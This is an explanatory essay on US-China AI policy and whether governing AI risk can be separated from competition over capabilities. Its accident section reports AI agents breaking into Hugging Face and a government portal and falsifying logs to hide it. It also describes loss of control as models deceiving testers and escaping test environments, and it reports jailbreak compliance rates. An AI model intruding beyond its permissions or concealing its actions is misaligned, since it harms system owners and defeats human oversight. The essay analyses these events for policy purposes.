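# Can the governance of AI risks be separated from competition over AI capabilities?

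## What separating AI risk from AI competition would mean

The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), compete to build the most capable systems, and those systems can do harm in either country, whoever built them. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposed that the two governments deal with the risks separately from the competition. "The key is to decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities," Xiao wrote in *Beyond the AI Race*, adding that this would not be easy. The essay appeared in *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), a collection that the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a US policy organisation, published ahead of that month's summit in Beijing. Two months earlier, Xiao's *Inflection Point in an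 Era of Distrust* (2026) had argued for limited cooperation on risk that would keep the competition within bounds without trying to end it.

In this debate, a capability is something an AI system can do, so a state or company gains capabilities by having a better system. Risk governance covers the rules, tests, information sharing and agreements meant to prevent harm from AI systems.

The verb "decouple" can mislead here, because in writing about the United States and China it usually means cutting economic ties. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used it in that sense when he said on 10 November 2026 that his government aims to "de-risk, not to decouple", a remark about trade that appears in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xiao proposes separating discussion of AI risk from discussion of AI competition, not cutting economic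 ties. The same essay counts "technological decoupling" among the things that make shared risks harder to manage, so Xiao wants the two economies to stay connected.

### What the two countries compete over

The most visible contest is over models, the trained programs at the core of systems such as chatbots. According to *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026), American companies pursue the most capable models with the best chips and very large data centres, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption of cheaper, more open ones. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, which means their developers publish the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model. Most leading American models are closed, and users can reach them only through the company's own service.

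Countries also compete over whose AI models are adopted. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and share models, now build on Chinese ones. American firms use Chinese models too. Airbnb, for example, reportedly runs a customer service application on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba (MacCarthy, 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*).

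Chips are the second object of rivalry, and here the US government has the advantage. Its main instrument is export controls, which limit selling technology abroad or giving foreigners access to it. As of November 2026, the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get from the American company Nvidia was the H200, which is not Nvidia's best and required a licence. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time also covering chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The controls now extend to AI models as well. MacCarthy describes a de facto licensing regime in which US officials use export controls to decide which American models are available to the general public, which only to approved users, and which to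 nobody.

Talent is harder to confine to one country. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that Bill Gates set up in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, and in 2015 one of the lab's teams introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced the field. American and Chinese researchers still write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries.

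Xiao noted in March that official American documents treat AI as decisive for national security, military superiority and economic competitiveness. If that is right, each government has reason to care about relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with its rival. A joint project might make both countries safer and still look like a bad deal to Washington if China gained more from it. According to Xiao, officials test any such proposal by asking, "Does it advantage the other side?"

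### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are broad social effects such as those on employment. The debate over whether governing AI risks can be separated from competition over capabilities mostly concerns malicious use and malfunctions.

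Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI. For example, a group might use a model to help it build a biological weapon. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists that possibility among the shared concerns.

An accident is harm from an AI system that nobody intended. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, often online, broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents were built with models from the American company OpenAI, and they tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to the broadcaster VOA. Nobody appears to have ordered either intrusion.

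Loss of control is worse, because people can no longer correct or stop the system. The Hugging Face break-in was not a loss of control, because people contained the agents, with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. An actual loss of control would be a model that deceived its testers, broke out of its test environment and kept improving itself without anyone being able to intervene. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a guidance document without legal force, names all three behaviours as risks, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Control may also be lost more slowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes, in discussing loss of control,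 that developers already use AI systems to do much of their safety and oversight work. If the supervising system is unreliable, people may not learn in time that the supervised one has gone wrong.

Open-weight models show that the same activity can be both a way to compete and a source of risk. Chinese companies win users abroad by publishing their models' weights, and publication cannot be undone. The Singapore Consensus warns that once the weights are out, the risks spread across borders irreversibly and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. A rule about releasing weights therefore affects both risk and market share.

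### Three senses of separation

Xiao's sentence leaves open what exactly would come apart from what, and it allows at least three readings.

In the weakest sense, separation means that the governments discuss AI risks in talks that exclude chips, trade and their other disputes. Bessent described something like this on 20 November 2026, after the summit in Shenzhen. He said President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he said this understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls four days before he spoke.

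The opposite practice is issue linkage, which makes cooperation on one matter depend on concessions or behaviour in another. In trade, for example, China's government has tied larger purchases of American farm goods to tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The equivalent in AI would be a government that agreed to safety talks only if the other side relaxed its chip controls. Even advocates of separation ask for milder forms of linkage. In September Xiao urged both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. That request keeps chips out of the talks themselves, but it treats restraint over chips as a condition for the talks to be useful.

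Separable knowledge is the claim about technology that one country can share what makes AI systems safer without making its rival's systems more capable. The obstacle is dual use, where the same knowledge or tools serve both safety and capability, or both defence and attack. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that safety technology is often dual-use. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes the model better behaved but also more useful, which is a gain in capability by any ordinary standard. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon carry a different hazard, since they can expose sensitive information about the weapons.

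Some safety knowledge can be shared safely between rivals. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Cooperation also doesn't always require sharing knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, which means working on something jointly, from coordination, which means acknowledging a common goal and pursuing it independently. Two governments could coordinate by each promising to test new models before release, using their own methods, without having to share techniques.

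The third reading, a separable outcome, is the hardest to satisfy because it requires total risk to fall while competition continues. A safety measure can work as intended and still fail this test. Suppose a shared safety method halves the chance that any one system causes a serious accident, but competition leads companies to release three times as many systems. The expected number of serious accidents then rises by half.

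None of these implies the others. Talks can exclude chips and meet on schedule, yet end in general statements that lead no company to do anything differently. The agenda is then separate, but total risk is unchanged. Knowledge can be shareable without talks, as with permissive action links. RAND found that circumstances tended to favour sharing the technology with China and Pakistan as well, but that the lack of any US history of engagement with either country on the subject impeded cooperation. The outcome can also improve with no talks and no sharing. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users, partly from fear that the United States could turn those models against Chinese networks. If fewer people can obtain a dangerous model, the risk of misuse may well fall, even when the motive for restricting it is rivalry.

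### Four positions

Analysts and officials who disagree about Xiao's proposal often disagree about different readings of it. Their views fall roughly into four positions.

Xiao argues that the United States and China should manage the risks they share while continuing to compete. This approach involves a separate agenda for risk and a separable outcome, but it requires separable knowledge only on selected topics. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) presents the American version, in which the race can become safer without the United States trusting China, sharing its leading models or slowing down.

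Supporters of a second position put the American lead first because they see it as the best protection. Bessent takes this view of what he calls "dangerous" Chinese models, but he also defends the understanding on military AI, so the position is compatible with a narrow separate agenda. Supporters deny that much safety knowledge is separable. They also deny that the outcome is separable, because they think the level of risk depends on who is ahead. They worry in particular about verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping its word. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," said David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, in remarks that Associated Press reported.

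Others want the two governments to negotiate over safety and access to technology together, because China has little reason to accept limits on its AI while the United States restricts its chips. They reject a separate safety agenda and expect any reduction in total risk to come from a deal that covers both. Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes of International Studies, writing in the NCAFP collection, listed trade, technology and Taiwan as Beijing's priorities for the May summit, and looser export controls among its hopes. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, says the underlying objection is that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

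The last position holds that the race is the danger, because it pushes developers to build more capable systems faster than anyone can make them safe. People who hold it can support separate talks and shared knowledge, but they deny that the outcome can be separated from the race. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, has argued along these lines that developers may need to "pace" their work if models outstrip the safeguards. His company also says that the United States must protect its lead over China, so one person can hold parts of two positions. But when China catches up, someone who thinks safety depends on winning will want to speed up, while someone who thinks the race is the danger will think that is when slowing down matters most.

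## The case for managing shared risks while competition continues

Xiao's proposal rests on an argument from self-interest. The argument works even if neither government cares about the other's welfare, and it should hold whichever country has the better models.

The case for managing shared risks begins with harms that cross borders. Daniel Castro, vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, distinguishes these from domestic harms in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025). If a self-driving car fails in Shenzhen or San Francisco, he writes, the damage is local, and each country can deal with it through its own regulations and liability law. He puts biased algorithms and privacy breaches in the same class. But a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks endangers people everywhere, including in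 countries that had no part in building it.

Neither government can prevent such harms alone. American law can make American developers refuse a terrorist's requests, but the terrorist can then try a Chinese model. How much this matters depends on how good the Chinese models are. If they were ten years behind, the United States could prevent most of the harm by controlling its own companies. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that no such gap will last. They wrote in April 2025 that Chinese systems tended to match the best American ones within months, and that export controls had slowed China's progress but would only delay its development of very powerful AI. Later events have mostly supported their argument. In September 2026, Xiao described the shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had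 come to the best American models.

Each country therefore gains when the other takes precautions. Suppose that in a given year American systems have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that reaches both countries, and Chinese systems independently have a 3% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 4.9%. If China halves its risk, the total falls to about 3.5%. To get the same result alone, the United States would have to cut its own risk by about three-quarters, and even eliminating it would leave the 3% from China. These figures are illustrative, and the example assumes that the precautions do not change the balance of capability.

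Castro concludes that rivals can do this kind of work without trust or political alignment, and Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, takes a similar view in China Daily. The conclusion is strongest for precautions that a country would want anyway. A government that learns of a better test for dangerous biological skills has little reason to ignore it, so nobody needs a promise that it will use the test. Delaying a new model by six months is different, because the developer loses customers and perhaps its lead. Each country would do best if only the other delayed. Shared interest still gives both a reason to agree to a delay, but each would need a way to check that the other had complied.

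### What enemies have in common

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin made the case for managing shared risks during the nuclear arms race in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). At the time, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), the United States and the Soviet Union were both proposing complete disarmament but deliberately arranging the steps so that the other side would object. Schelling and Halperin set aside the question of how to end the rivalry. They wrote that the military relation between potential enemies is not "one of pure conflict and opposition", because both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limit the violence if war comes.

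Arms control in their sense could be a treaty, a tacit understanding or a step one country took by itself. It could even involve more of certain weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same period, likewise says that arms control doesn't necessarily reduce the level of armament.

In 1960, Schelling was concerned with the problem of surprise attack. If a country's missiles are easy to destroy on the ground, its leaders may feel that they have to fire early in a crisis or lose them. Protecting the missiles removes that pressure, so Americans could be safer when Soviet missiles were harder to destroy. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a reprint of his 1960 essay, argues more generally that a Soviet gain was not necessarily an American loss, since both countries could lose together. Working with an enemy on such measures was therefore compatible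 with a national military policy. An American official could likewise see a benefit to the United States when a Chinese laboratory learns to contain its AI agents.

Schelling's work supports cooperation between rivals, but it gives no particular support to the idea that cooperation must be kept separate from competition. In the preface to a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalled a scholar who had known that conflict and common interest could coexist but had assumed they were "essentially separable, not aspects of an integral structure". It surprised Schelling that anyone needed to be told otherwise. A well-protected missile, for example, is both a weapon and a safeguard, so it can't be treated as purely a matter of competition or of cooperation. Schelling and Halperin wanted arms control and military strategy to have substantially the same aims. Brundage and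 Werner come close to this view of AI. They favour safety talks alongside vigorous competition, but they concede that one can't simply compete on all capabilities and share all safety, because the two are "deeply intertwined".

AI also differs from missiles in who has the expertise. Governments owned the missiles and employed the people who understood them. Much of the knowledge about AI is held by companies, universities and specialist groups, while governments have the authority to make policy and manage crises. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and says both countries have it. So two governments may agree on a precaution and then find that they lack the staff to judge whether their own companies have taken it.

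### When an accident looks like an attack

Xiao adds that the rivalry itself creates a danger: "What is, in fact, a failure may be perceived as intent." Suppose an AI system malfunctions and disrupts a power grid in the rival country. Officials there have little time or evidence, and they already distrust the country the system came from. They may decide that the disruption was deliberate and retaliate, which would turn a fault that engineers could have fixed in a day into a security crisis.

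Unlike terrorism with AI, this danger can begin with a failure that isn't itself catastrophic. Most of the harm comes from the response, and the worse relations are, the smaller the failure that could provoke one. AI makes the problem harder because the systems act quickly, which leaves less time to investigate, and because their workings are opaque, so even the developer may struggle to explain what happened.

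The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified the logs, as a human intruder would have, which gives some idea of how hard it is to tell whether someone ordered a break-in. OpenAI and Hugging Face were both based in the United States, so no foreign government had to decide whether it was under attack. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese ministry's network, Chinese officials would have had evidence of concealment and an American origin, and would have had to take an American company's word that nobody had ordered it.

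That case is hypothetical, and Xiao gives no example of a government mistaking an AI failure for an attack. The argument relies on plausibility and the nuclear precedent. Schelling and Halperin had already listed avoiding false alarms as one reason for enemies to collaborate, and Xiao cites the Cold War hotlines as a model.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao proposes four first steps:

1. technical exchanges on how to evaluate the safety of AI systems;
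2. joint or parallel exercises in which officials work through imagined AI incidents, especially system failures that the other side might misinterpret;
3. talks on terminology and on how each country classifies risks;
4. ways to communicate about AI incidents, above all when nobody is sure who or what caused them.

Only the exchanges on evaluation would do much to make the systems safer. The other steps would mainly help keep the governments from misunderstanding each other. That fits the argument, because better testing can make accidents rarer but can't show that a particular disruption was an accident. A message from the government responsible might, but a government that had ordered an attack would also claim it was an accident. The recipient therefore needs another reason to believe the message, such as technical evidence or a history of honest reports, and the exercises and exchanges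 could help provide one before a crisis.

In a September essay, Xiao goes further and suggests that relevant agencies in each country name emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller system for crises. Xiao also suggests that the governments identify kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and explore voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both would regard as unacceptable. A negative list is a larger commitment than a contact point because it covers what governments do on purpose, and each would have to give up, at least on paper, operations that it might want to carry out.

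Xiao acknowledges obstacles, including some on the Chinese side. Beijing had called for substantive technical talks but, as of September, had not publicly set out an agenda or specific objectives. Unofficial meetings of experts, known as Track II dialogues, had fared better. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) reported in May that they had continued quietly for several years, covering loss of control, cyber threats and biological risks. By September, though, Xiao was warning that researchers had fewer and fewer opportunities to meet directly. Xiao wrote that researchers needed to be able to join such talks without worrying that this would make future travel or academic exchanges harder.

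### How much the governments would have to agree

Writers who accept the shared-interest argument disagree about how the US and Chinese governments should act on it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026), a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel", which requires very little formal agreement. Each government keeps advancing the technology while also reducing its risks, because it believes that doing both serves its own national security, whatever the other government does. The most important decisions are then domestic, and binding agreements are a bonus.

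Talks still matter in this version because they give each side information. If American and Chinese leaders know nothing about each other's testing, Sheehan argues, each will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win the race, and may be tempted to do the same. During a dialogue, American officials can often tell whether the Chinese side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards, though he doesn't expect them to believe a counterpart who merely says that Beijing takes it "very seriously". The Americans become more confident about what the Chinese understand, which Sheehan distinguishes from trust because they remain unsure of Chinese intentions.

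Sheehan also thinks each country can teach the other something. American researchers have more experience with the safety of the most advanced models. Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system of mandatory registration and testing, which he says did not dramatically slow innovation. He would share techniques that make a rival's model much safer and only slightly more capable, and would discuss testing methods only in general terms when the details were too risky to share.

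Sheehan opposes loosening chip controls in return for more safety measures from China. He argues that a government that adopts a precaution only as a concession will carry it out half-heartedly, and that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to bargain. His approach is robust because there is no deal to break, but this also limits what it can achieve. It leaves burdensome precautions, such as delaying a release, to domestic politics in two competing countries, and a little more information about the rival may not be enough to persuade either one to adopt them. Sheehan says that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

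MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, adopt Sheehan's idea of parallel action and describe the meetings it would require. Technical experts from government agencies in both countries would meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a short list of risks. The list would include cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. The experts would discuss ways to keep models inside safe environments and testing methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Neither side would give anything up in return for action by the other.

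MacCarthy and Schonander exclude three subjects to protect this exchange. The first is export controls. They point out that even Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, accepts safety talks that leave out chips. They also exclude Chinese access to the most capable American models because it is politically impossible in Washington, although they grant that it might help Chinese institutions defend their networks. Finally, the United States would not press China to restrict its open models. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies in the name of safety, and the Trump administration itself encourages American open models.

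The most serious of these exclusions is open-source policy. Experts could still discuss how to make open models more secure, but MacCarthy and Schonander acknowledge that nobody has solved that problem. The governments would not negotiate over whether a developer should publish a dangerous model's weights at all. Others who favour cooperation would start close to that question. The computer scientist Stephen Casper argues in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* that both countries have a converging interest in overseeing the most advanced open-weight models. If he is right, MacCarthy and Schonander have given up one of the more useful subjects in order to keep the talks uncontentious.

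Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whose proposal MacCarthy and Schonander discuss, wants a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments would set red lines around cyber operations that use AI, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models, and the use of AI by third parties such as terrorists. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much for the next phase of talks, and would consider red lines only after a gradual process had restored a minimum of trust. Xiao's argument is a reason to move faster, because an accident could be misread before that trust exists. The risks on Triolo's list also differ in whether the governments share an interest in preventing them. Both lose if terrorists make a pathogen, but if one steals the other's model, the thief gains at the victim's expense. A red line against theft would therefore regulate the competition itself, and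 shared interest alone does little to support it.

Castro proposes that the United States and China keep their separate regulations while their researchers work together on safety. The researchers would share records of incidents and vulnerabilities, compare how models fail, and run joint red-team exercises under academic or multilateral arrangements that protected intellectual property. They could also study how to detect leaked models and stop people from altering a model to remove its safeguards. Castro also sees a commercial reason to cooperate, because a major accident in either country could bring a worldwide backlash and duplicate testing requirements in third countries, which would slow both American and Chinese companies.

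Castro's claim that none of this requires trust seems too strong for vulnerabilities. A company that reports an unrepaired flaw to a rival has to trust the rival not to exploit it. The reports can also increase suspicion. Xiao recounts that China's national vulnerability database identified what it described as a backdoor in Claude, Anthropic's AI model, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao lists the episode among the signs of growing mistrust. Sharing accident records after developers have fixed the cause would be easier and would preserve much of what Castro wants.

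In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept much more conflict than the others. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They apply the shared-interest argument mainly to terrorists and other rogue actors. They argue that rival states have a "shared imperative" to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from such people, and they draw a red line at open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist. In other areas, the states would compete openly to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI.

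Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence to address the danger that one state might seize decisive power through AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might act covertly, launch an open cyberattack or, in the extreme case, strike its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response, so none would have to trust another's promise.

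*Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that mutual deterrence would prevent a race by slowing both sides, but objects that it risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

Xiao's worry about accidents also counts against MAIM. Sabotage under MAIM is supposed to make AI projects malfunction, but they also malfunction without sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage and escalates needlessly. That helps when sabotage has occurred, but not when an official sees a data centre fail for no clear reason and has to decide whether a rival did it.

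## The case for putting the American lead first

Deterrence by sabotage would keep any country from getting decisively ahead. Those who put the American lead first want the United States to get further ahead and stay there, and for some of them safety is a main reason. They do not deny that the United States and China share risks. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, accepts that reducing these risks will eventually take cooperation, but he thinks China won't cooperate until the United States is much further ahead.

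### What a lead could buy

Anthropic makes the safety argument at length in its policy paper *2028* (2026). The company has a stake in the outcome because its models compete with Chinese ones. If Chinese models are only a few months behind, an American company that holds back a release for testing may lose customers to a product nearly as good, and a government that requires the testing may fear that it is handicapping its own industry. With an American lead of 12 to 24 months, a short delay is much less risky, and democracies have what Anthropic calls "critical breathing room" to set rules.

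Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview shows how a lead in AI can give defenders time to fix software. In April 2026 the company announced that the model had found previously unknown software flaws, and that only selected organisations would get access so that they could make repairs. Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs that month as in an average month of 2025. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, a version with safeguards reached the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Those weeks would have helped defenders far less if a Chinese company had published the weights of a model equally good at finding flaws in April.

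A lead also determines who gets a dangerous system first. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model before an American one, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It cites a US government test in which testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, and DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. It also says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation by 2025. The research group Concordia AI later found that 5 of 10 leading Chinese developers had reported results with at least one release in the past year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Half is still a low share,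 and the two counts can't establish a trend because their samples differ.

### McGuire's plan

McGuire worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department during Trump's first term, and later led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with AI models. He expects it to refuse any limit that would stop it from catching up, as long as it believes it can. If it did sign one, he thinks, it probably wouldn't comply, and nobody could verify whether it did.

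He also points out that American and Soviet nuclear negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months later, their governments signed agreements on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China's leaders have had no such experience. So the United States can wait for an AI disaster to change their minds, loosen its chip controls and hope for good faith, or widen the gap until China wants a deal.

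McGuire chooses the last of these and calls it "maximum pressure". He estimates that the United States could extend its lead from eight months to 18 or 24 by closing the loopholes in its export controls. He also says that the capability of AI models as hacking weapons is doubling every four months. If that rate held for both countries, a rival eight months behind would have a quarter of the leader's capability (two doublings), and one 24 months behind would have a sixty-fourth (six doublings). This arithmetic shows why he calls the longer lead "an eternity in AI development", although capability isn't really a single quantity.

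A China that far behind would see American AI as a grave threat. McGuire expects that it would then value an agreement that put even "modest constraints" on American capabilities. It would have little bargaining power and would keep its promises for fear that superior American models would detect any cheating. He also told Politico, according to Domino Theory, that a larger lead would let the United States write the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them.

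McGuire agrees with Xiao that safety talks should leave out export controls, but he doesn't think a serious safety agreement could avoid limiting capabilities. It would probably constrain China's development of AI, he writes, and Beijing would treat any limit on its capabilities as arms control. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this would turn an exchange of good practice into a negotiation. Their objection applies more to his eventual agreement than to the talks he proposed for 2026, because he wanted Trump only to create the conditions for an agreement while in Beijing. By the autumn he thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could allow, though VOA reports that he still saw value in dialogue as a way to build confidence.

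McGuire's plan depends on two things he doesn't explain. He says any agreement with China now would be impossible to verify, but he expects better American models to make cheating detectable later, without saying how a model would find a secret training run. He also assumes that fear would lead China to negotiate. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the aggressive American approach could instead trigger a conflict. A government that expected to be helpless in two years would have a reason to try the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

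### Talks as a trap, and promises nobody can check

Much of the American distrust of talks goes back to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Some Americans are similarly suspicious of China because they recall earlier negotiations, such as those over its entry into the World Trade Organization, in which Beijing pleaded that it was behind and won terms that Washington later regretted.

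Seth Center, who led the State Department's team in Geneva, described a newer danger in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). The heads of the best American AI companies now say publicly that their systems may be unsafe and that development should slow down, and Beijing could let the Americans struggle with that problem while Chinese companies keep selling their models around the world. Center nevertheless thinks that more Chinese researchers take the risks seriously than in 2024, and that China's leaders speak about them a little more openly. Dialogue can also inform the United States as well as China. Former US officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that it gives Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

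R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises the United States to talk to China about AI but sign no agreement, because an agreement is a bigger risk than a conversation. Its best example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while the countries that complied restrained theirs. The institute expects AI to be at least as hard to police. The number of weights in a model is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same from outside as one that breaks it.

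The institute's other example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, fits the argument less well. That treaty limited the tonnage of battleships, which inspectors can measure, and Japan withdrew from the system openly in 1934. The other navies suffered because they had planned their fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The example shows the risk of relying on a treaty that a rival may leave, even when everyone can check compliance.

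Promises about AI also differ in how easy they are to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published its test results before a release, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a laboratory has stopped training a model at an agreed level of skill. R Street's warning is strongest for promises that are hard to check, which are also the kind McGuire eventually wants. R Street itself would settle for crisis channels and voluntary norms.

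### What the US government says

The Trump administration wants the lead too, but its officials rarely present it as a way to buy time for caution. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", directs US agencies to spread American AI abroad and to resist China's influence in organisations that set international rules, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). An executive order on AI exports, issued the same month, aims to get American technologies, standards and governance models adopted worldwide so that the United States stays dominant, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Under this policy, the two countries also compete over who writes international rules.

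Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took that policy to the UN Security Council in September 2025. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes him as saying that the United States rejects "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He also called concern about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, an "ideological fixation". In New Delhi the following February, he argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition and protects established companies, the Daily Tribune (2026) reported. McGuire thinks the dangers are real and wants a lead to deal with them, whereas Kratsios doubts that they justify such rules. But Kratsios was objecting to control by international bodies, which leaves room for talks between two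 governments.

Trump has been less consistent. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, reporters asked him whether it should. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help with the risks, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In November he told the CBS programme 60 Minutes, "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. His claim that China has none, quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, is wrong, given the mandatory registration and testing that Sheehan describes. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he said that AI had "some bad elements" to manage carefully, but that the United States would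 oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

### How large the lead is, and whether it can last

Estimates from 2026 put the American lead over China at between a few months and a year. In May, McGuire put the gap at eight months, and Anthropic put it at "at least several months" but warned that such figures are uncertain. Center said in September that Chinese companies were only a few months behind. In November, Trump said the gap was one year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). A gap in months normally means how long ago the best American model could do what the best Chinese model can do now, so it varies with the test. All of these estimates are well below the 18 to 24 months that McGuire wants.

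The lead looks especially short given the American advantage in hardware. McGuire says that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as US firms this year. If so large an advantage in chips has produced a lead of only eight months, tighter controls might not extend it much. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected in May that Chinese models would soon match the American models of that time in both capability and risk. According to The Wire China, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby has gone further, arguing that the chip controls have failed and that the United States should seek a safety agreement with China instead.

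McGuire and Anthropic reply that Chinese companies get around the controls by smuggling American chips, renting them in data centres abroad, and training their own models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). In one case, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Higher spending should also help the United States stay ahead. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

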